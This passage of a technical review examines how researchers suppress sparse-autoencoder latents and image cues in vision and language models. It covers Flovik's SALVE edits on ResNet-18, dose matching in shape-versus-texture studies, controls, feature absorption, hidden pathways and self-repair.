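The seeds also shared one sparsity coefficient, λ₁, and Flovik found that this setting affects how well SALVE can suppress a class. When a low λ₁ leaves several latents responding to the same class, suppressing one leaves the others in place. The same classifier can therefore differ in its reliance on the dominant latent, depending on how the evidence is split among latents. Suppose a church photograph has a margin of 5 and the church evidence adds 8 points to it. If one latent carries all 8 points, the prediction flips at s = 0.63.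 If two latents carry 4 points each, completely removing either one doesn't change the prediction.

Using the same coefficient for two networks does not ensure the same sparsity. Doubling all the activations multiplies the squared reconstruction error by four but the penalty by only two, which shifts the balance between them as much as halving the coefficient would. Comparing networks at similar reconstruction error and a similar number of active latents would be fairer. Flovik gives no curves for a range of coefficients and leaves a detailed study to future work.

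### The same network trained differently

Changing the classifier had a much larger effect than changing the autoencoder's seed. Flovik fine-tuned several versions of ResNet-18 on Imagenette with different initial weights and training settings, and the classes that resisted suppression varied between versions. A high threshold for churches in one trained network therefore can't be generalized to churches or to ResNet-18.

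Batch size, the number of images used in each weight update, had the clearest effect. With batches of 8 to 16, moderate values of α reduced accuracy to near zero for every class, and the curves for different classes stayed close together. With batches of 64 to 128, the thresholds were more scattered and often higher, and ablation could fully suppress only some classes. In some experiments, accuracy on a class levelled off well above zero, or fell and then partly recovered at higher α.

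Training moves a network's weights towards a minimum of the loss. The minimum is flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it quickly. Earlier work had linked large batches to sharp minima. Flovik proposes that networks at sharp minima have more entangled features, so suppressing one latent leaves much of the evidence for the class in place. Flovik also proposes that the noise of small batches leads to flatter minima with more separate features.

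This would explain both the scatter and the plateaus, but Flovik reports no measurements of sharpness or entanglement for these networks. A simpler explanation is that the large-batch networks received fewer updates. For a fixed number of passes through the data, batches of 128 give one sixteenth as many updates as batches of 8. The last layer of each network started from new weights, so fewer updates could leave it less well matched to the activations. Training the large-batch networks for as many updates as the small-batch ones would test this. If the scatter remained, the next step would be to compare decoder lengths and margins across the networks before looking for entanglement.

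The biases may be enough to explain the partial recoveries, without reference to minima. At very high α, only the biases decide SALVE's predictions, so a class with a relatively large bias can regain accuracy however its features are arranged. Repeating the sweep with fractional removal would show whether the recovery is a property of the network or an artifact of the edit.

### A ranking that changed with the doses

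Experiments that suppress cues in the input image show most clearly how much comparable doses matter. They address an old dispute about whether convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by shape or by texture. The best-known evidence comes from cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) describes the usual score, which is the number of predictions that match the shape divided by the number that match either cue. If 5 of 100 predictions match the shape and 15 match the texture, the network has a texture bias of 75%, although the other 80 match neither. The score also measures which cue the network follows when the two conflict, not how much it needs each cue in ordinary images.

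Burgert and colleagues therefore suppressed one cue at a time. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly preserves edges, and disrupted shape by shuffling patches. The table gives the share of original accuracy that remained.

| | Texture | Global shape, grid size 3 | Local shape, grid size 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
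| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude from the gap between 80% and 28% that the standard network relies mainly on local shape. But the ranking depends on the grid size. At grid size 3, disrupting shape did slightly less harm than reducing texture. The human results suggest that the doses were also unequal, since people lost 2% of their accuracy with the filter and 24% with the finer shuffle. The filter and the coarser shuffle were about equally hard for people, and at those doses the standard ResNet-50 kept 80% and 83% of its accuracy. People were nearly perfect in both conditions, so this comparison matches the doses only roughly, but it doesn't support a large difference between reliance on shape and on texture.

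Shuffling also adds grid lines to the image. Burgert and colleagues tested their effect by drawing the lines from a shuffled image onto the original. At a grid size of 8, the lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50 to 54%, while full shuffling reduced it to 7%. Almost half of the loss therefore occurred without moving any patches, although the lines themselves interrupt some contours.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the two kinds of suppression on one scale. Their Semantic Degradation Index estimates how much harder a transformation makes it to tell the categories apart. They compute it in four steps:

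1. Divide each image into 21 overlapping regions of three sizes and use wavelets to measure the coarse and fine detail in each region and colour channel.
2. Using only the original images, find up to 15 combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories.
3. Calculate the separability J, which is the scatter between category averages divided by the scatter within categories.
4. Apply the same measurements and combinations to the transformed images and compare the two values of J.

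The index is then

SDI = 1 − J_transformed / J_original

If J falls from 4 to 1, for example, the index is 0.75. Jiang and colleagues reduced texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly instead of cutting it up. They applied both at many strengths and compared accuracy at similar values of the index. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion, so by this measure they relied more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

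Besides matching the edits, Jiang and colleagues replaced patch shuffling with a gentler shape edit and the bilateral filter with a harsher texture edit. These replacements may account for much of the reversal. At the single settings they tested before any matching, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion. ResNet-50 kept 64% under blur and 72% under distortion. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, Gaussian blur removed more texture and more shape than the bilateral filter did. Applying the index to the original filter and shuffle would show how much of the reversal comes from matching alone.

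The index also depends on its handcrafted features. These are independent of the networks under test, which avoids the circularity of matching doses by their effect on the output. But wavelets are more sensitive to some kinds of damage than others, and networks and people may weigh the damage differently. If the index understates the damage from blur, the matched blur is too strong and the networks seem more reliant on texture than they are. Understating the damage from distortion has the opposite effect. Jiang and colleagues found broadly similar trends with three other measures of separability, but these mainly test the formula in step 3, not the choice of wavelets.

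Jiang and colleagues also fitted the combinations to the same 800 original images that set the baseline, using up to 512 components with only 50 images per category. With so many components, the original images can look better separated than new images of the same categories would. Part of the index may therefore reflect any movement away from the fitted positions rather than a loss of information about the category. Fitting the combinations on a separate set of images would remove this problem. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the operators, models, dataset and reference features they used.

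Comparing networks on the same transformed images avoids the matching problem, because every network receives the same dose. Modern training raised ResNet-50's accuracy under the finer shuffle from 28% to 62%, and that improvement doesn't depend on how shuffling compares with blur. But it may not mean that the network relies less on local shape. Burgert and colleagues point out that some training augmentations resemble the suppression tests, so a network may do better partly because it was trained on similar images.

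## What a causal reading assumes

Flovik brought ResNet-18's accuracy on church photographs close to zero by weakening its last-layer weights along one latent's direction. Anyone who repeats the experiment with the same network, photographs and edit should get the same predictions. A stronger claim is that the network relies on the concept of a church building to recognise churches.

The stronger claim also assumes that the edit changed only the named feature, that the network could process the edited activations normally, and that nothing else carried or restored the same information. The result must also hold for other photographs and for the human label given to the latent. A suppression curve can look regular even when one of these assumptions is false, so each needs its own test.

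### Edits that change more than the named feature

By design, SALVE's edit affects more than its target, because it weakens entries that other features also use. Subtraction removes only the latent's own contribution, but that contribution may serve more than one concept.

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied an extreme case. They trained small autoencoders to compress 16 features into four numbers, and placed two of the features, A and B, in opposite directions along one line. Projecting out that line to remove B also removed A. Across 30 models, the mean squared error in rebuilding A rose from 0.020 to 0.046. If the two directions are not exactly opposite, a linear edit can delete B and preserve A, but it must amplify some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine between the directions. This minimum is 2.3 when ρ is −0.9.

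Signed latents like SALVE's could have this problem too. If one latent were positive on churches and negative on golf balls, setting it to zero would remove evidence for both classes. The golf ball curve from the same sweep would show the damage if the classifier needed that evidence.

### Latents that miss part of their concept

A latent can also cover less than its label suggests. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in Gemma-2-2B that activated on most words beginning with S but not on "short". Instead, a separate latent for the word "short" carried the first-letter information. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's, but it was about five times as active. Zeroing it on "short" had by far the largest effect of any latent on the model's ability to name the letter. When Chanin and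 colleagues first removed its "starts with S" component, zeroing the rest no longer had a significant effect.

They call this feature absorption and trace it to the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present at strength 1. Two separate latents rebuild the activation with values of 1 each, for a total penalty of 2. A single latent that points along the sum of the two directions needs a value of only √2, or about 1.41. Since "short" always starts with S, the autoencoder can use the merged latent for that word and keep the general one for other words. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity did not solve it.

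A linear encoder like Flovik's can do the same thing by subtracting the amount of "short" from the amount of "starts with S", which gives 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short".

A tower latent could be inactive on photographs of Gothic cathedrals because a cathedral latent has absorbed the tower feature. Suppressing the tower latent would then leave the classifier's output on those photographs unchanged at every dose, and the church curve would understate how much the class depends on towers. An experimenter can check for this by collecting photographs in which people see a tower and testing whether the latent is active in all of them.

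### What a control has to match

Editing a network does some damage whichever feature is edited, so a sweep needs controls. A reconstruction-only run measures the autoencoder's own errors. Suppressing randomly chosen latents shows whether almost any latent would have had the same effect. However, most latents of a sparse autoencoder are inactive on a given image, so zeroing a randomly chosen one usually changes nothing.

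Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They subtracted latents tied to a single word from language models' activations and measured how much that word's logit fell. They also subtracted control latents, each with an average activation within a factor of two of the tested latent's. In 178 of 208 layers, the logit fell significantly more with the tested latents than with the controls, so activation size alone cannot explain the effect.

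Comparing the ablation with a random direction of matched size tests whether any change of that length would have the same effect. In a network with many positions, the length should match at each one. In Zhang and colleagues' test of "himself" against "herself", matching at each position left an average difference of 0.012 logits from the reference edit, compared with 0.085 when only the total length matched. Random directions are also a weak control. In a space of 512 dimensions, a random direction typically has about 4% of the largest possible alignment with a class's weights, so it barely moves the logit. Latents active on the same class are a stronger control.

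Flovik reports no control with random features. The other classes' dominant latents partly serve as a control, because suppressing them apparently left church accuracy high. This means that not every latent would produce the church result, but the result could still depend little on what the autoencoder learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders with decoder directions frozen at random values still scored 0.57 to 0.62 on a test of causal editing, and concludes that success at editing cannot by itself distinguish learned directions from random ones.

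Two controls would address this in SALVE. The first freezes a decoder at random values, trains the rest of the autoencoder, and sweeps its dominant church latent. The second shuffles the values of |c_j| among the 512 entries, which keeps their sizes but breaks their link to churches. If either version suppressed churches as selectively as the original, the curve would provide little evidence about the learned feature.

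### Eight features in an aircraft classifier

Sharma's aircraft study included a random-feature control and a reconstruction baseline. Sharma fine-tuned ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, to sort photographs into 70 aircraft families, and it reached 92.2% accuracy on the test set. The network's last feature stage represents each image as a 7 × 7 grid of patches, and Sharma trained the autoencoder on single patches. The eight ablated latents covered parts such as landing gear, cockpits, fuselage windows and the struts between a biplane's wings.

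Sharma tested each latent on the 50 test-set patches that activated it most, where an effect should be easiest to find. One edit zeroed the latent only at the selected patch, and another zeroed it at all 49 patches of the image. Sharma made the same edits to a randomly chosen latent. All drops are relative to the reconstruction-only run.

| | Chosen latent, one patch | Random latent, one patch | Chosen latent, all patches | Random latent, all patches |
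|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in true-class logit | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.098 | 0.000 |
| Average drop in margin | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.113 | 0.001 |
| Predictions changed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The one-patch effect is tiny partly because the network averages the 49 patches before classifying, so a change at one patch changes the average by only a 49th as much. Across the whole image, the chosen latents supported the true class, but far too weakly to decide a prediction. The random control is less informative than it looks because Sharma did not match the random latents for activity, so many of them were probably zero already.

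The results for individual latents show that a classifier can depend heavily on a region but get almost none of the evidence from it through the latent that marks it. One latent responded mainly to flap track fairings, the housings under an airliner's wing that cover the flap mechanism. Blurring the area around its patches changed 54% of predictions, the most for any of the eight latents, but suppressing the latent everywhere lowered the true-class logit by only 0.012, the least of the eight.

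### Why SALVE could suppress whole classes

Sharma's null result and Flovik's near-total suppression are compatible because the two experiments used different operators, doses and features. Even the same latent in the same image can produce both results.

Suppose a church photograph has five activation entries. The first four each add 3 points to the church logit, and the fifth adds 5 points to a rival's logit. The tested latent's direction is 0.5 in each of the first four entries and zero in the fifth. The latent is only slightly active and accounts for 0.4 of the 12 points added to the church logit.

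| Edit | Church logit | Rival logit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 5 | Church |
| Subtraction, s = 1 | 11.6 | 5 | Church |
| SALVE, α = 1 | 6 | 5 | Church |
| SALVE, α = 1.5 | 3 | 5 | Rival |
| SALVE, α = 2 | 0 | 5 | Rival |

Subtraction can remove at most the latent's own 3% of the score. SALVE can remove the whole score if the experimenter raises α far enough, because all of the score passes through entries that the latent uses.

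The features differed as well. Flovik's autoencoder describes whole images from ten classes, and SALVE uses the latent most active on a class. Sharma's autoencoder describes small patches from 70 classes, so it can divide the evidence for a Boeing 737 among many latents, and Sharma chose latents for their variety rather than their effect on a class. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could subtract SALVE's dominant latents from ResNet-18's activations. If church accuracy still fell close to zero at s = 1, the choice of feature would explain most of the contrast with the aircraft study. If accuracy stayed high, the operator and dose would explain more of SALVE's result.

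### Activations the network never produces

Training adapts a network's later layers to the activations that real inputs produce. An edit can create combinations of activations outside that range, and the later layers may respond in ways that no real input would cause. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that several common interventions create such combinations. The change is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it is a problem if it activates "hidden pathways" that real inputs leave inactive, because the output may then change through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. The paper offers no general method for distinguishing harmless changes from harmful ones.

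This matters less when the edit comes just before a linear last layer, because that layer applies the same weights to every vector and has no dormant units to switch on. SALVE can still produce sets of logits that no photograph would, especially at high α, where every logit approaches its bias. If more layers follow the edit, they may contain dormant pathways that it could activate.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created hidden pathways in four language models by adding groups of 24 units, so that they would know when an intervention had used one. The units were inactive on every benchmark prompt but could activate when an edit pushed later activations out of their usual range. By switching the units off, they could identify interventions that had produced the intended answer only because of these units.

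An edit can succeed through the wrong mechanism even when the edited activation lies close to natural ones. Liu and Chen tested how well distance from natural activations detects such edits, using AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, because edits that worked through a planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than genuine edits were.

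Their alternative looks at the layers after the edit. It reruns the edited network with every later neuron held within the range that it shows on natural inputs with the same output. If M is the logit difference between the two answers, the score is

HPC = max(0, sign(M) · (M − M_clamped)) / median |M| on natural inputs

The Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC) is 0.6 if an edit gives a difference of 4, clamping reduces it to 1, and the natural median is 5. As a detector, HPC reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when just the combination of neuron values was unnatural. A low HPC is therefore useful evidence against a hidden pathway, but it cannot rule one out.

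A suppression sweep could use the same check at every dose:

1. For each class, record every later neuron's range on unedited images that the network assigns to that class.
2. At each dose, find the predicted class and rerun the edited image with the later neurons clamped to that class's ranges.
3. Plot how much of the predicted class's margin disappears, alongside the same figure for unedited images.

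If the two figures diverge above a certain dose, the curve beyond that dose may reflect abnormal activity. Applying the same doses to a random direction of matched size gives a second check, since general damage should appear there too.

The risk appears to vary between models and methods. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did when one method was applied to subject–verb agreement. That method searched for an effective direction outside the part of the activation space that normally carries the answer. Removing a fraction of an existing latent involves no such search, so it is probably safer, but Liu and Chen did not test it.

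Replacement values from realistic images reduce the risk further. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of a vision transformer's activations with values from photographs whose main object had been replaced with a plausible background. A sweep could use the latent's value on the altered photograph as the baseline, which would give each image the kind of partner that the signed dose axis requires. At full dose, the latent would then have a value that a realistic image produces. The other features would keep their original values, though, so the combination may still be unnatural.

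### Duplicate features and flat curves

Two features are redundant if the network can make the right prediction with either one alone. Suppressing one of them then gives a flat accuracy curve, even if the network normally uses both. Let a and b be the fractions that remain of two duplicate church features. In one hypothetical network the features add up, and in another only the stronger one counts:

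additive margin = −3 + 4a + 4b

either-or margin = −3 + 8 · max(a, b)

| Suppression | Additive margin | Either-or margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Half of one feature | 3 | 5 |
| All of one feature | 1 | 5 |
| Half of both | 1 | 1 |
| All of both | −3 | −3 |

Both networks classify correctly while one feature remains, and both change their prediction when 62.5% of each feature is removed. In the additive network, suppressing one feature still lowers the margin by that feature's contribution. In the either-or network, the margin stays the same unless both features are suppressed, so only joint suppression reveals the dependence. A useful measure is the margin lost when both features are suppressed together minus the sum of the margins lost when each is suppressed alone, which is 0 in the additive network and 8 in the either-or network. If the features are subtracted before a linear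 last layer and there is a single rival class, this difference is always 0, because the either-or pattern requires a nonlinear step after the edit.

Suppressing several latents together requires its own control, because removing more latents usually does more damage whatever they represent. The experimenter can rank latents by their contribution to the margin, suppress them in progressively larger groups, and compare each effect with that of suppressing an equally large group of similarly active latents. For Flovik's tower latent, the ranked group would include the latents for stained glass and steeples.

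Redundancy also depends on the autoencoder. After removing a single-word latent, Cho and colleagues read the word's rank directly from the activations of the same layer. They counted the word as recovered if it stayed within about twice its original rank. Later layers could not have restored the word before this reading, so the test isolates redundancy. The recovery rate was 96% to 98% in two Llama-based models with one family of autoencoders, and 62% and 71% in two Gemma-2 models with another. The models differ as well as the autoencoders, so the gap has at least two possible causes. But latents for the same words also had measurably different effects in two families of autoencoders trained on the same Gemma models. A curve that is flat with one autoencoder may therefore not be flat with another.

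Even when suppression succeeds, the network may still contain the information. Samanta and colleagues trained 100 of their small networks to suppress the output for feature B while keeping the encoder fixed. The output's AUROC for detecting B fell to 0.505, but restoring a single bias brought it back to 0.815. SALVE leaves the activations untouched, so when accuracy reaches zero, everything ResNet-18 had encoded about a church is still present, but the edited last layer no longer turns it into the right prediction.

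### Compensation in later layers

Compensation is a change in later parts of the network that offsets an edit. It cannot explain why some classes resist SALVE, because no layers follow SALVE's edit. It is also an unlikely explanation in Sharma's experiment, where only the pooling and classifier layers came after the edit. Compensation is a serious concern for edits made earlier in a network.

Language-model researchers usually call compensation "self-repair". *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another increased its effect on the output. Ranking components by the damage from ablation can therefore give a misleading picture of the intact network. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined the final feed-forward layer after the ablation of an attention head. In one example, the 1,000 neurons that did the most to repair the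 output accounted for about half of the total change in the layer. In almost all the cases examined, the strongest of these neurons had been erasing part of the signal for the answer before the ablation, and they erased less once that signal was weaker. Smaller changes in many other neurons suggested that other mechanisms also contributed.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that this kind of standing opposition explains self-repair in general. They set the one or two core neurons that carried the true-or-false signal to a dose λ, then measured what each later neuron or weight direction contributed to the correct answer. To do this, they replaced its activation with its value on the opposite statement, computed with the core at the corresponding dose, and recorded the loss of margin. Between λ = 1 (no edit) and λ = −1 (full reversal), they modelled this contribution as a straight line:

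E(λ) = own + γλ

Here, *own* is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is the strength of the connection to the core. Of the 81 later directions that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were "counterweights", which have a negative slope and oppose the core's signal, and 16 were "relays", which have a positive slope and pass it on. One Gemma neuron reduced the combined margin on true and false statements by 2.1 in the intact model but increased it by 1.1 when the core was fully reversed.

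Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. This makes a sudden switch unlikely for most of these directions, though other smooth curves could fit nearly as well. Later directions whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output also tended to have larger slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.73, so the connection seems to exist before any ablation.

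In practice, the difference affects the shape of a sweep's margin curve. Suppose a feature contributes 6 points and the total margin is 5. In one network, a counterweight always cancels a third of the feature's contribution, so the rest of the network contributes 1 point. A second network has no counterweight, and the rest of it contributes −1 point. It also has a backup that switches on once half the feature is gone.

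| Fraction removed | Margin with a counterweight | Margin with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Full ablation gives the same result in both networks, but the intermediate doses show a straight line for the counterweight and a bend for the backup. In the first network, the feature's total effect is 4 points, and the sweep measures it correctly. The 6 points are instead its effect with the counterweight held fixed. Bends have other causes too, such as normalisation, so the experimenter would also need to track the suspected backup at each dose.

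Ahmad and colleagues' evidence is strong for the directions they tested but narrower than their general claim. They chose directions linked to words such as "true" and "false", so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not be typical. They also studied only one task at one position in the text, and 13 of the 81 directions failed their test. In a separate task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten attention heads that the edit could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. Standing opposition therefore explains much of the apparent self-repair, but these results don't rule out backups that switch on elsewhere.

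Experiments by Ahmad and colleagues also support testing features jointly. Three of the four models had two core neurons. In Mistral, editing both at lower doses moved the opposing directions by more than the sum of the two separate effects. They attribute the excess to the signal that one core neuron still carries when only the other is edited.

### Other images and human labels

A bootstrap interval covers new samples of the same kind of image, not photographs from a different source. Imagenette's test churches come from the same collection as its training churches and may share viewpoints and backgrounds. To test whether the curve generalises, an experimenter should fix the latent and the doses, then repeat the sweep on churches from another collection. Flovik's single outside photograph, of a church and a golf ball, can't establish a threshold. Sharma's 50 patches per latent are the most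 strongly activating examples, so the average effect on ordinary photographs could be even smaller.

The label a person gives a latent needs separate evidence, because the suppression curve is the same whatever the latent is called. Flovik supports the golf ball label with activation maximisation, which starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to make a latent as active as possible. The resulting image shows a golf ball's texture. This is good evidence about what activates the latent, but the latent may also respond to other things in ordinary photographs, and the prediction could depend on those instead.

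Sharma's latents show how approximate such labels can be. The latent whose top patches all came from Boeing 737s responded mainly to rear landing gear and sometimes to the engine area. A general landing gear detector should also respond to other airliners, so "lower fuselage of a 737" might be just as good a label as "landing gear". Suppressing the latent on photographs of 737s cannot show which label is more accurate.

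A label can be tested if it predicts which images suppression should affect. If a latent is labeled "tower", people who haven't seen its activations could sort church photographs by whether a tower is visible. Subtracting the latent should lower the margin more in the photographs with towers. The experimenter could then remove the towers by inpainting, as Żukowska and colleagues did with whole objects. The latent's activity should fall, and suppressing the latent should have little further effect. If it stays active, it is responding to something else and needs a new label, even if the suppression curve is unchanged.
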